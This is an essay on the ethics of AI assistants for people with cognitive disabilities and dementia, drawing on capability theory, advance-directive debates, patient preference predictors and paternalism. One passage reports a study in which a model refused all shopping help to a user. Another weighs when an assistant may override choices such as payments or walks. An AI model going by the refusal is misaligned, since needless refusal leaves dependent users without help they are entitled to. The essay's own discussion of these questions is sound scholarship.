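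The philosopher Linda Barclay argues in *Disability with Dignity* (2018) that theories of distributive justice often give unclear support to disabled people's actual demands, and she develops a separate account of dignity. An assistant that discussed a man's bowels with his carer as though he weren't in the room would insult him without removing any of his options. Nussbaum can answer that her list of capabilities covers this case, because affiliation includes freedom from humiliation. But a developer who measured only what users can do might well miss the insult.

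Silvers and Stein also worry that, in practice, raising people to a minimum can be painful for them, and that others may blame those who decline. They mention the pressure on deaf people to accept cochlear implants because hearing is the typical way to communicate. An assistant could apply similar pressure by prompting a user to do speech exercises every morning. Nussbaum would let a competent adult refuse, so the designers should make refusing easy and not have the assistant ask again the next day.

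### When functioning becomes the goal

Nussbaum's exception for compulsory schooling rests on the capabilities that children will need as adults, so it doesn't apply to an adult who will never be able to make the choice in question. For such an adult, the case for aiming at the functioning is that offering the option doesn't give them the capability. An option gives someone a capability only if, with support, they can notice it, favour or reject it, and make it happen. If a woman can do none of this for dental care, an assistant that books a dentist only when she asks would leave her with bad teeth, so its goal has to be healthy teeth.

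The same woman may be able to choose her clothes, so carers and designers have to decide activity by activity, and only after offering her the choice with pictures, with real objects and at different times of day. A person who keeps turning her head away from a spoon is rejecting something, even if she can't say what. Practical reason is a special case, because reasoning that someone else does for a person isn't her own functioning. Nussbaum wants practical reason to run through all the other capabilities, and says that people who are well fed but have no say in how they are fed are being looked after like infants. Where functioning is the goal, an assistant can still leave the person the choices she is able to make, such as what to eat first or who sits with her.

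Nussbaum's other answer is guardianship. In a 2009 article she argued that equal respect requires giving people with cognitive disabilities the vote and a place in the jury pool, with a guardian to exercise these rights for anyone who can't. Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, examine her hardest case, a person who can't form any view about whom to vote for. They object that the guardian's vote is the guardian's own act, because a vote expresses a judgement and this person has made none. The right to vote also includes the right to vote badly, which a responsible guardian could never use on someone's behalf. Few people think it insults 12-year-olds to deny them a vote, so equal dignity doesn't seem to require a vote.

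Wasserman and McMahan compare Nussbaum's plan with a more modest one by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, which survives these objections. In it, trustees represent the interests of people who can't do so themselves, without pretending that those people have voted. Jamie's father, Michael Bérubé, raises a different difficulty in *Equality, Freedom, and/or Justice for All* (2009). Disability studies has tended to emphasise disabled people representing themselves, which is hard to reconcile with guardianship for people with severe disabilities.

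Software would also make a poor guardian in politics because one model could decide many people's votes. A human guardian who votes for one other person casts two votes, including her own, whereas a model acting as guardian for 100,000 people would cast 100,000 votes based on the same training. An assistant could remind a human guardian of polling day or gather evidence about what a person needs from the council, but it shouldn't choose the candidate.

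### A minimum that depends on the person

If a single list of capabilities applied to everyone, a care home would always be failing someone like Sesha, however well it looked after her. London and Heidari avoid this result because their minimum, θ(c), can fall when a profound disability puts the usual level out of reach.

They don't say how far θ should fall. The table shows two residents' scores for control, on a scale from 0 to 4 with a usual minimum of 3.

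| | Alone | With ordinary care | With the best available support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with a profound disability | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Man with a milder disability | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both residents get ordinary care. Suppose an assessor sets the woman's minimum at 1 because her disability is profound, and leaves the man's at 3. He is one point short and has a claim to better support. She already meets her minimum, so she has no such claim, even though better support would help her just as much. Lowering the minimum for people with greater needs therefore reduces the duty to help them. If the minimum, θ, always dropped to a person's current level, nobody would ever be below it.

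McMahan (1996), in *Cognitive disability, misfortune, and justice*, argues that severely cognitively impaired people aren't unfortunate in the relevant sense, because their lives are good relative to the well-being their native capacities allow. He also argues that others don't owe them duties of justice.

London and Heidari would surely resist this, since they lower the minimum only where the usual level is impossible. But what is possible for the woman depends on her support, which might include a skilled companion and a switch for requesting music, company or quiet. These belong to her resources x and social conditions s in their notation, and they say θ doesn't depend on either. So the assessor can't tell from c alone where to stop.

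Letting θ depend on c also creates a problem over time, because c includes acquired skills. Suppose a man with early dementia pays his own bills and scores 3 for control. An assistant takes over all his paperwork, and two years later he can't follow a bank statement and scores 1. If an assessor recalculates his minimum from his present characteristics, it may also have dropped to 1, and the assistant passes a test that it made easier. London and Heidari could reply that losing track of a bank statement is hardly a profound disability, so his minimum stays at 3. That reply weakens as the disease advances and the usual level moves out of his reach.

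### Fixing the minimum by the best available support

A better rule ties the minimum to what the person could reach with the best available support. Let θ_k be the usual minimum for capability k, and let m_k be the highest level this person could reach with the best support that anyone has shown to work for people in a similar condition. The person's own minimum is then

θ̂_k = min( θ_k, m_k )

The woman's minimum becomes 2 and the man's stays at 3. With ordinary care, each is one point short of their minimum, so their claims are now equal. The rule never requires the impossible, and it keeps the usual minimum of 3 on record for the woman too. Nobody fails her by not getting her from 2 to 3, but that gap is still a reason to look for better support, which is much of what Nussbaum wanted from a single list.

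To account for lost skills, the assessor should calculate m_k from the characteristics the person would have had if their helpers had kept them in practice. If dementia alone would have lowered the score of the man with the bills to 2, then his minimum is 2. He scores 1, so the assistant caused the missing point. Estimating what would have happened is hard, but without that estimate, an assistant's makers would benefit from the decline it caused.

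The formula treats each capability separately, but the woman may not be able to reach the highest score on all of them at once. For example, the companion who helps her choose her music can't take her swimming at the same time. The standard should instead be a whole life she could lead with that support, where no other life available to her is better on every capability. In this comparison, any score above the usual minimum counts as just reaching it.

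The phrase "best available" also leaves open how much money should be spent. A trained companion around the clock would help many people, and Wong calls the difficulty of limiting such claims the "Bottomless Pit Problem". A government may be unable to afford to bring everyone up to m_k, in which case it should say so rather than lower m_k and report that everyone has reached the minimum. A company's duty of positive help is narrower and wouldn't normally include providing a companion.

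Ignorance of people's potential can also lower m_k. When doctors expected nothing of children with Down syndrome, few people had tried to teach them, and an honest assessor would have set their minimums far too low. Even Wasserman and McMahan, who are sceptical about what surrogates can achieve, agree that people's potential is often unknown and easy to underestimate. An assistant that tries new kinds of prompt and records what works could raise these estimates.

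### Thinking with a prosthesis

The life-plan duty requires considered values, and some people can't form a view of a good life unaided. In 2009, the philosophers Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis proposed that a trustee can do some or all of this thinking for a person without substituting the trustee's own ideas, much as a prosthetic leg does some of what a missing leg would have done. They required that the person be the sole inspiration for the resulting view, that every part of it be particular to that person, and that the trustee keep their own personality out of it.

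An assistant could try to learn what matters to a man with a severe intellectual disability who doesn't speak and lives in a shared house. Suppose its records show that he laughs at the allotment, goes quiet in the shopping centre and pushes the tablet away when it shows the bingo hall. The assistant could suggest to the staff that he cares about being outdoors with people he knows. Over the next few weeks, it could show him pairs of photographs, note which ones he touches, and revise the suggestion.

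Wasserman and McMahan doubt that this makes a person the author of anything. They point out that a tailor makes the suit even if the customer shows where it pinches. Their objection concerns people who lack self-consciousness and can't reason about what to do. They accept that people with milder limitations can make real decisions with help. The man with the photographs might belong to either group. If he corrects the suggestion, for instance by handing back the allotment picture and fetching one of his sister, he is at least a co-author. If he only shows pleasure or discomfort, the staff have learned what he enjoys, which they should use in his care but shouldn't call his conception of the good.

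McCarthy and Howard, in *Supported Decision-Making*, think the invisible trustee is the wrong ideal even among humans. People often want help from a particular friend because of that friend's judgement and affection. McCarthy and Howard prefer the model of an octopus, whose arms explore with some independence while the brain keeps overall control. A trustee may contribute ideas, as long as the trustee can't impose them. They would protect the person's "evaluative perspective", meaning a stable pattern of loves, dislikes and interests, whether or not the person has ever reflected on it. Their process has five conditions:

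- The trustee can publicly justify the decision in terms of the person's evaluative perspective.
- The person has had the opportunity to contest both the decision and the trustee's authority.
- Nothing the person does can be read as contesting it.
- The person regularly gets the chance to confirm the trustee.
- The person can refuse a trustee without giving a reason.

As a trustee of the kind Silvers and Francis describe, a language model would have the advantage of having no inheritance to protect and no bad moods, but training gives it tendencies that it brings to every user. It might wrongly attribute the same love of gardening to a hundred people, whereas the mistakes of a hundred human trustees would vary. McCarthy and Howard's conditions are a better fit, provided that humans do some of the checking. When the man pushes the tablet away, he may be rejecting bingo or rejecting the assistant,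 and the assistant shouldn't be the one to decide which. McCarthy and Howard rely on third parties such as advocates and social workers to challenge a trustee's interpretation, and an AI trustee would need them more than a human one does.

The dispute over facilitated communication suggests a way to test whether the assistant's account of the man comes from him. In controlled tests, researchers showed the disabled person and the helper different pictures, and the typed answers usually named what the helper had seen. Developers could similarly start two copies of the assistant with different invented guesses about the man and let each work with him separately for a month. If each copy's account ends up close to its starting guess, the account came from the guess and not from him. If the two accounts agree, the developers should also compare them with accounts of the other residents, because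 descriptions that would suit anyone in the house probably come from the model.

These questions are hardest to answer for people whose disability began at birth. Wasserman and McMahan think the problem is much less acute for someone who once had fuller abilities, because a helper can draw on what that person said and valued. A woman with dementia, for example, has made decades of choices that can guide a helper, though she may no longer want what she chose.

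## Whose values count after cognitive decline

If dementia changes what a woman cares about, an assistant that protects her capabilities has to know whether to follow her current values or her earlier ones. Philosophers have debated this mainly when discussing advance directives, in which people say how others should treat them once they can no longer decide for themselves.

### Margo and her earlier self

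Margo was a real woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease. *The problem of value change* (Sergeant, 2024) recounts that she listened to the same songs repeatedly and couldn't remember the names of the people who looked after her. She was also cheerful and enjoyed reading and painting, and the writer who first described her case thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had said years earlier that she wouldn't want doctors to extend her life if she developed dementia, and that she now had an illness they could cure.

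Dworkin thought Margo's doctors should follow her earlier wish. He distinguished experiential interests, in having enjoyable experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, from critical interests, in having the things one values come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* illustrates critical interests with a sailor who wants his wooden boat to survive. People can preserve the boat for his sake even after he dies. If Margo thought that a life with dementia would be degrading, then on Dworkin's view prolonging it damages her life as a whole, even if her days are pleasant.

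Dworkin also argued from autonomy, which he valued because it lets people express their own character. Someone without a coherent sense of self can't do that, so the decisions she made while she had one should stand. He called this precedent autonomy. It applies only once a person has lost the general ability to act from her own convictions, not as soon as she finds a complicated medical choice too hard. His argument therefore gives no reason to overrule a woman with early dementia who turns down Sunday lunch.

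The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argued in 1986 that a decision can affect only the patient's present and future, and should therefore serve the patient as she is now. Davies, in *Diet, Changing Desires, and Dementia*, finds one of Dresser's examples especially compelling. A woman once valued physical pain for religious or philosophical reasons. She now has dementia, has forgotten those reasons, and is frightened and in pain. Hardly anyone would withhold pain relief for the sake of her earlier critical interests. The example shows that such interests don't always take priority, but it doesn't settle what to do when respecting them would harm the person much less.

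Instructions like Margo's may also rest on a poor forecast. *Relating to the end of life through advance care planning* found that negative images of dementia often influenced people's ideas about their future care. According to *It changes your mind*, most people write directives before they have had time to learn how far they might adjust. Dworkin could reply that Margo feared indignity rather than misery, so her happiness doesn't prove her wrong.

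The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska thinks Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines two abilities that dementia often separates: the ability to hold values and the ability to act on them in a complicated world. She describes a patient who couldn't name the day of the week or find her way to the bathroom, but who volunteered for research because she believed she should help other people. Jaworska's paper *Respecting the Margins of Agency* uses this kind of evidence to argue that people with dementia can still form critical interests. If so, their present values have authority, and their helpers should work out how to put those values into practice. An AI assistant could do much of this work.

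Karin Jongsma objects that people with dementia don't choose what they forget, so the values they have left shouldn't take priority over the ones they lost. Sergeant answers with the case of Carl, a teacher who watched his grandmother stop recognising him and asked not to be kept alive in that state. A car crash then erases his memory of her illness, and when his doctor reminds him of the request, he no longer thinks it matters. Carl didn't choose this change either, but his new view clearly counts. But he can consider the old request and reject it, which many people with dementia can't do. His case shows that an unchosen change of values can have authority, not that it always does.

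### A vegetarian asks for sausages

Suppose a woman has been a vegetarian for fifty years because she believes it is wrong to kill animals for food. She now has fairly advanced dementia, and she tells the assistant that orders her groceries to buy sausages.

She may not be asking for meat. *Loss of capacity and requests for meat*, guidance from Vegetarian for Life, a charity that campaigns for older vegetarians and vegans, notes that many vegetarians say "sausage" at home when they mean a vegetarian sausage. Others may want what they see on a neighbour's plate without realising it is meat. The assistant should therefore start by offering vegetarian sausages. The philosophers' views conflict only if she refuses these and keeps asking for pork.

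| View | What settles the matter | What the assistant orders |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Her lifelong conviction, if she can no longer run her life by convictions of her own | Vegetarian sausages |
| Dresser | How she fares now | Pork, if she enjoys it and it doesn't make her ill |
| Jaworska | What she still values | Vegetarian sausages if she still cares about animals; pork if she no longer does and it matters to her to eat what her friends eat |

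Jaworska's view requires the most from the assistant because it has to find out what the woman cares about as well as what she asks for. Vegetarian for Life describes an animal rights campaigner with dementia whose care staff fed her meat because she "wouldn't know any different". She still called herself a vegan. She had kept the value and lost only the ability to recognise what was on her plate, so she needed somebody to check the ingredients for her.

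Davies sides with Dresser on pain relief and on saving Margo's life, but is less sure about serving meat to someone who was vegetarian before her decline. A vegetarian meal usually does her no harm, and carers often have little evidence that her preference has changed until they decide to offer meat. Her commitment is also a moral one, unlike a wish for an intellectual life, though Davies admits that he may be favouring a value he happens to share. His best reason is that the vegetarian meal does little harm, which no longer holds if she refuses to eat it.

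A milder form of this happened to Oscar, a Swedish vegan with Alzheimer's disease. The charity V for Life reports that staff gave him meatballs by mistake and he liked them very much. According to Tom (2024), in *4. Exploring ethical dilemmas in dementia #DementiaActionWeek*, a Swedish ethics committee judged that serving him meat was the best solution.

The assistant could also remind the woman of what she used to believe. Vegetarian for Life asks whether such reminders are helpful or coercive, and discusses a Mrs F, whose husband reminded her of her earlier wishes while her carers did not. A single neutral reminder tells the woman something she has forgotten, but repeating it at every meal would put pressure on her. If she still asks for pork over several weeks after hearing it, the assistant should probably order it. Because the assistant buys pork for other customers, concern for animals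 would be a weak reason to refuse her.

Vegetarian for Life's solution is to serve mock meat that looks like everyone else's food. This is a good compromise as long as nobody lies about it. If the person eating it asks whether the sausage is pork, the assistant should say no.

This depends on knowing why she gave up meat. Dworkin holds that a moral or religious conviction can outlast the dementia, but a dislike of the taste can't. Care homes often rely on a written "life story" for this information, and Sweden aims for 98% of residents in dementia care to have one. Harnett and Möllergren (2026), in *Before, Behind and Beyond*, note that family members often take over the writing as the disease advances. An assistant that copied the word "vegetarian" from such a document could easily record her diet correctly but get the reason for it wrong. Harnett and Möllergren's interviews with 17 Swedish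 care staff also suggest that staff don't treat the life story as fixed, and that they make room for people to change.

### How well relatives know what a patient would want

Law and medicine have two standards for deciding on someone else's behalf. Under substituted judgement, the decision-maker chooses as the person would have chosen, given that person's values. Under best interests, the decision-maker chooses what would be good for the person. The usual order is to follow an advance directive if there is one, then to use substituted judgement, and to fall back on best interests when nobody knows enough about the person's values. The two standards often recommend the same thing, because most people's good includes getting what they care about as well as generic goods such as comfort and a long life.

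*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. Dresser rejects the moral claim, while the research on relatives concerns only the factual question.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies in which surrogates, the people who would decide for a patient, tried to predict which treatments the patient would say they wanted in imaginary situations. Across 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question. If 68% of patients would refuse a treatment, a surrogate who always predicted refusal would also score 68% without knowing anything about the individual. *Prediction of life-story narrative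 for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate* adds that talking about treatment beforehand didn't significantly improve accuracy. It also cites a study in which 78% of surrogates thought more about the patient's well-being than about the patient's preferences, so some of them may not have been trying to choose as the patient would have (substituted judgement).

*Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) reports that surrogates' predictions had a median accuracy of 71% in scenarios involving dementia or other cognitive impairment, with a range from 33% to 100%. Both extremes came from one study of only 14 pairs, in which every surrogate who had watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who had only heard a description.

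Most of this research is about treatment at the end of life, so it is little help with everyday choices such as groceries. In a more relevant 2009 study from the same review, 267 pairs answered questions about 24 values and preferences. Surrogates generally knew which ones mattered to the person but underestimated how much 16 of them mattered. For example, a daughter may know that her mother is a vegetarian but not realise how strongly she feels about it.

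### AI models that predict a patient's preferences

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use surveys to estimate what people tend to want based on characteristics such as age and religion. Critics objected that this treats a patient as a member of a group. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own emails, posts and medical records, then using it to predict what the patient would choose.

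Nobody has tested the full proposal, but simpler versions predict patients' choices about as well as relatives do. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best accuracy was 70.6%, higher than the participants' own partners achieved. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4 reached about 70% after seeing some of each patient's other answers. Newer models may do better.

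In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that a personalised patient preference predictor (P4) is unnecessary if a patient's emails reveal what he would want, because his family can read them. If they don't, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people's writing and expresses the result in his style, so the family can't tell that it is a guess. Marchegiani recommends software that instead searches his messages and returns the relevant passages word for word, with their dates and context.

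The dilemma leaves out evidence that is spread thinly. Two hundred messages might together suggest an attitude that no single one states, and a model could detect it where a search would not. But the family can't check the model's impression the way they can check a quotation. The daughter of the woman who wants sausages would find three old letters about why her mother stopped eating meat more useful than a figure of 92%.

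A further objection would apply even to a perfect predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who called advance directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". Writing a directive is an act, much like signing a will. If a man never signed a will, even an excellent prediction that he would have left his house to his sister doesn't make it hers.

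Relatives may also come under pressure. *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that an accurate predictor might oblige families and doctors to follow it, even when they think a different choice would be better for the patient. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates liked the idea of a predictor, but a major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made.

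Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that a predictor has to be compared with relatives, who are wrong about a third of the time, and that it should inform people rather than replace them. That is a fair answer on accuracy, but it doesn't help with Margo's case or the vegetarian's, because their predictor estimates the preferences a patient held when last autonomous. A model trained on the vegetarian's letters might predict with 99% confidence that her earlier self would refuse pork, and Dresser would still ask why that should decide what she eats today.

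AI may be more useful before the person loses the ability to decide. *PreCare* (2025) describes three AI assistants that help people explore their values and record decisions about future care. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that a predictor draft an advance directive, which the person then corrects and approves. The final directive is the person's own decision, even if the first draft was poor.

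### Binding a future self

A man with early dementia might tell his assistant to block scam calls or limit his purchases later on. Philosophers call this self-binding, and often compare it to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska could all accept the block on scam calls. Losing his savings would hurt the later man as much as the earlier one, and neither would want to be robbed. He may want to talk to the friendly caller from "the bank", but only because he doesn't know it's a scammer. A spending limit is harder to justify. Suppose he set it at £50 a week because he was proud of being thrifty, and he now loves buying presents for his carers, which he can afford. The limit no longer protects him from any harm he would recognise, and only enforces a thriftiness he has lost. On Jaworska's view, his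 generosity should take priority.

An assistant should follow such an instruction later only under certain conditions:

- The user understood the instruction when giving it, and tried it out for a few weeks.
- It says what triggers it and what the assistant will do. "Hold any payment over £200 to a new recipient for two days" is clear enough, while "keep me safe" would let the assistant do almost anything.
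- It records the user's reason, so that others can tell when the reason no longer applies.
- The assistant uses the mildest measure that works. It might take a message from an unknown caller, who could be the hospital, instead of cutting them off.
- Nobody who profits from the restriction controls it. This rules out a son who expects to inherit the money, and a company that exempts its own shop from the limit.

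While the user still understands the instruction, he should be able to cancel it whenever he likes. But a fraudster may phone him and talk him through cancelling it. To guard against this, he could agree in advance that cancelling takes 24 hours, which would outlast most such calls without binding him for long to an instruction he no longer wants.

Once a test of capacity shows that the user no longer understands the protection, the assistant shouldn't remove it because of one angry "turn it off." But if he objects on several different days while he is calm, the assistant should refer the matter to a person he named beforehand. If that person doesn't respond within a week, the assistant should loosen the spending limit but keep blocking known fraudsters. He gains nothing from their calls and could lose his savings in an afternoon.

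The wording of an advance instruction can also leave room for later wishes. Vegetarian for Life suggests asking carers to "please consider" mock meat if the writer ever appears to want real meat, and accepts that no advance plan can be completely fixed. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a binding advance decision can only refuse medical treatment. An instruction to an assistant would count as a written statement of wishes, which anyone deciding in the person's best interests must consider but may depart from.

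### Keeping both lives available

A capability theorist might hope to avoid choosing between the earlier and the present self. In London and Heidari's model, the assistant would then protect both the lives that are best by the person's earlier considered values v and those that are best by their present values. For example, it could keep both kinds of sausage in the freezer.

Preserving options is less neutral than it looks. The vegetarian's critical interest was in not eating animals, and having an alternative in the freezer doesn't satisfy it. Someone who has forgotten her objection to pork will very likely eat it if she is offered it every evening. A rule of preserving options would also always favour treating Margo's illness, because her death would close every option. Dresser would welcome that result, but Dworkin would say that following the rule means ignoring Margo's instruction.

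Postponing a decision can still be sensible when waiting does little harm. A family can rent out their mother's house for a year instead of selling it, and see whether she settles in the care home or keeps asking to go back. With a progressive disease, though, she may be less able to take part in the decision by then, so the assistant should ask her what she thinks at the start and record her answer.

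When a decision can't wait, someone has to judge whether the earlier person's interests or the present patient's matter more. McMahan gives priority to the earlier person, who was rational and autonomous for the longer and more substantial part of the life. Jaworska replies, in unpublished work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, that a period of dementia at the end can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life, whereas the present patient's survival is at stake. Her argument is more persuasive in Margo's case, because Margo would lose everything she now enjoys. It also supports giving the vegetarian pork sausage if she has begun to go hungry without it, but not if she enjoys vegetarian sausage just as much.

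## When an assistant may override a user's choice

A woman who asks her assistant to buy sausages comes to little harm whichever kind it buys. But if a request could lead to a user losing their savings or their life, the assistant may have a reason to do something other than what the user asks.

### What counts as paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* proposes three conditions for calling something paternalistic:

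- An action or omission interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy.
- The person has not consented to it.
- The only reason for it is a belief that it will be good for that person.

An assistant can influence a user without overriding the user's choice. When it informs, it gives the user a fact, such as that a caller's number is on a list of known frauds. When it persuades, it gives reasons and leaves the decision to the user, although repeating the same reasons every ten minutes amounts to pressure. When it nudges, it changes how it presents the options without removing any or making them harder to choose. A cafeteria nudges its customers by putting the fruit at eye level. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, call it libertarian paternalism because it is meant to make people better off by their own standards while keeping every option open.

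*Ethics, design, and implementation criteria of digital assistive technologies* (Köhler, Perry and colleagues, 2024) reports discussions with 13 people, including two with dementia, a carer, nursing staff and an ethicist. The participants objected to nudging as a way of choosing a device for someone with dementia, because they feared manipulation. A device can also nudge its user once it is in the home, and a voice assistant can't avoid this entirely because it has to read out one option first. It can at least choose an order that suits the user's own goals and explain that order if asked, since a nudge that works only while the user doesn't know about it is hard to defend.

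Refusing to help is more complicated. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) tested Claude 4.6, GPT 5.4 and Grok 4.1 on three scripted conversations, running each script 100 times per model. In one, a distressed 30-year-old asks which luxury item would make them look impressive. All three models usually answered that a bag wouldn't solve the problem, but GPT still supported the purchase in 74 sessions and Grok in 98. Claude never supported it and withheld all shopping advice. Three scripts are too few to show how often these models refuse in general, but the results do show that developers have reached different answers on whether to refuse.

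Claude hardly interferes with the 30-year-old's liberty by refusing to help, because they can look at handbags somewhere else. A man who can't use his hands and does all his shopping by voice may have nowhere else to look, so he loses the option if his only assistant refuses. A refusal that only expresses an opinion to the 30-year-old can therefore be paternalistic toward him. This is a reason for assistants to refuse dependent users less readily than other people.

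### Is the capability approach itself paternalistic?

Critics sometimes bring the charge of paternalism against the capability approach as a whole:

1. People are entitled to certain capabilities, whether or not they want them at the moment.
2. A person can lose a capability by not using it, or by neglecting something it depends on, such as food or medicine.
3. Whoever has to secure the capability therefore has a reason to make the person use it, or to stop the neglect.
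4. So the approach recommends paternalism.

Capability theorists reply that the helper's job is to secure the option, and the person decides whether to use it. People may decline what they are entitled to, just as citizens may decline to vote. This is a good answer to premise 3 in most cases. For example, an assistant does not interfere with a user's choice if it offers a lift to Sunday lunch every week and accepts "no" each time.

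The reply is weaker where using a capability now is the only way to have it later. In *Capability Paternalism*, Claassen (2014) examines the exceptions Nussbaum allows and finds five categories in which a capability theory more or less unavoidably promotes functionings. He warns that some of them could expand until they were no longer exceptions. Health might expand this way because nearly every capability depends on it, so an assistant could cite future capabilities as a reason to supervise what a user eats and drinks and when they sleep.

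Claassen thinks how far this goes depends on three further choices: how high to set the thresholds, how many capabilities to count as basic, and how to treat people who lose capabilities through their own decisions. Low thresholds would limit an assistant's interference but also reduce what it owes its users. A developer can avoid this trade-off by setting two levels. The assistant would offer help up to a generous threshold of health, but consider acting against the user's wishes only when there was a danger of death or serious injury.

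Some paternalism may remain even then, because somebody has chosen which options the assistant works to provide. Carter (2014), in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?*, argues that the only version free of all paternalism would also value freedom regardless of what it is freedom to do. An assistant guided by that value alone would have no reason to prefer offering a manageable bus journey over another brand of washing powder. This small degree of paternalism seems acceptable in return for useful help, as long as users can decline the offers and ask for something else.

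### The wrong train

London and Heidari think paternalism towards a competent adult is occasionally justified. They adapt a case from the philosopher Alan Goldman in which two friends are talking on a subway platform. One of them wants to take the A train uptown, but he is so absorbed in the conversation that he says goodbye and jumps onto a downtown train. His friend steps in after him, grabs his hand and drags him out. He is annoyed until she points out that it was the wrong train.

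She was justified, in their view, because four conditions were all true:

- **Known values:** she knew what he would choose if he were well informed and considering his own goals.
- **A missing fact:** he was ignorant of something that would have changed his choice.
- **No chance to explain:** she couldn't tell him in time for him to choose for himself.
- **Proportion:** what she did to him was no worse than what he stood to lose.

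If she had stopped the whole train from leaving, or injured him, she would have failed the test of proportion.

These conditions allow a helper to correct a person's mistakes about facts but not about values. Philosophers call this weak paternalism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a weak paternalist may restrain someone who jumps out of a window because he believes he will float gently to the ground, but not someone who jumps because he thinks spontaneity is important. Few people would let the second man jump, but most would suspect that he was ill, so their intuition doesn't show that it is right to overrule a considered value.

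One of London and Heidari's examples doesn't meet their conditions. They describe software that a person installs before going drinking so that they can't send messages they will regret. Once drunk, the person may still know every relevant fact, and the alcohol has only changed what they want. The block is legitimate because the person asked for it while sober. This makes it a consensual advance instruction, and arguably not paternalism.

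London and Heidari expect that overriding a user's choice will rarely be justified, and they don't recommend designing AI systems to act paternalistically. Helpers are often wrong about what someone else values, and a system that acts on such a mistake restricts the person without benefiting them.

### Money, medicine and a walk

The conditions give different results for three requests that an assistant for dependent users is likely to get. Each user in the table is assumed to be competent to make the decision.

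| | Sending £3,000 to a likely scammer | Skipping a tablet | Walking out alone at dusk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known values** | Almost nobody wants to be robbed | Unclear, since side effects may matter more to the user | Unclear, since the user may accept the risk |
| **A missing fact** | Yes, if the user believes the caller | Only if the user has forgotten or confused something | Only if the user is mistaken about, say, the time |
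| **No chance to explain** | The assistant can explain, but the user may not believe it | The assistant can explain | The assistant can explain |
| **Proportion** | A short delay | A question | Directions or company, but not a locked door |

The scam is the strongest case for interfering, but the assistant can rarely be sure that a payment is one. Suppose a user makes 500 payments a year, one of them to a fraudster, and a detector catches 95% of frauds while wrongly flagging 2% of honest payments. It will flag about ten honest payments for every fraud. An assistant that refused every flagged payment would leave the plumber and a grandson unpaid, whereas one that held each flagged payment for an hour and asked the user about it would do little damage. Similarly, British banks have been able since October 2024 to delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to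 suspect fraud.

Fraud victims often don't believe a warning because the fraudster has told them to expect it, so warning them may not count as informing them. John Stuart Mill argued that if a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, a bystander may hold him back to find out whether he knows the danger. An assistant may likewise delay a payment, which gives the user time to phone the bank on its published number. But suppose the user says that his online friend is probably lying to him, that he enjoys her messages, and that he can spare £20 a month. He is not missing any fact, so the assistant should send the money.

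The tablet is the weakest case for overriding a user's choice. A man might skip his water tablet on the day of a coach trip because it makes him need the toilet. The assistant can tell him what a missed dose could do and suggest asking the pharmacist whether he could take it in the evening. If he thinks he has already taken it, the assistant can ask him to check the pill box. Because it can explain, it isn't justified in going further, such as by reporting him to his daughter. If the tablet keeps him alive, the assistant has reason to explain more carefully and offer to put him in touch with a doctor, but it still isn't justified in going further, because a competent adult may refuse vital treatment.

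For the walk, the assistant could mention that it will be dark in half an hour and offer to guide the user home. Locking the door would be disproportionate and perhaps illegal. One participant in discussions that Köhler and colleagues held in Germany pointed out that door locks and locating systems can deprive someone of their liberty and need a judge's decision.

These verdicts depend on the user being able to understand an explanation and act on it. A woman with more advanced dementia may hear that it is getting dark, repeat it correctly, and still not connect it with finding her way home. London and Heidari did not write their conditions for users like her.

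### Capacity for one decision at a time

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 covers decisions made for people who lack the capacity to make them. It requires others to assume that an adult has capacity until someone establishes otherwise. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide before taking all practicable steps to help them do so, or merely because their decision is unwise. If the person does lack capacity, whoever acts for them must act in their best interests and consider whether a less restrictive option would achieve the same purpose.

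Under section 2 of the Act, a person lacks capacity in a particular matter if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes them unable to decide it at the time. Age, appearance or a diagnosis alone can't establish this. Under section 3, a person is unable to decide if they can't understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The woman with advanced dementia might lack capacity to decide whether to walk home in the dark, because she can't use or weigh the relevant information, but have capacity to decide whether to sit in the garden.

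A 2012 Court of Protection case about a woman known as KK shows how demanding these rules are. She was 82, had Parkinson's disease and vascular dementia, and wanted to leave a nursing home for her own bungalow. The professionals who assessed her thought she lacked the capacity to decide where to live. Mr Justice Baker disagreed. He found that nobody had described to her in detail the care she could have at home, so the professionals had not fairly tested whether she could weigh going home against staying. He also warned that people who care for vulnerable adults may be drawn towards the finding that better protects those adults.

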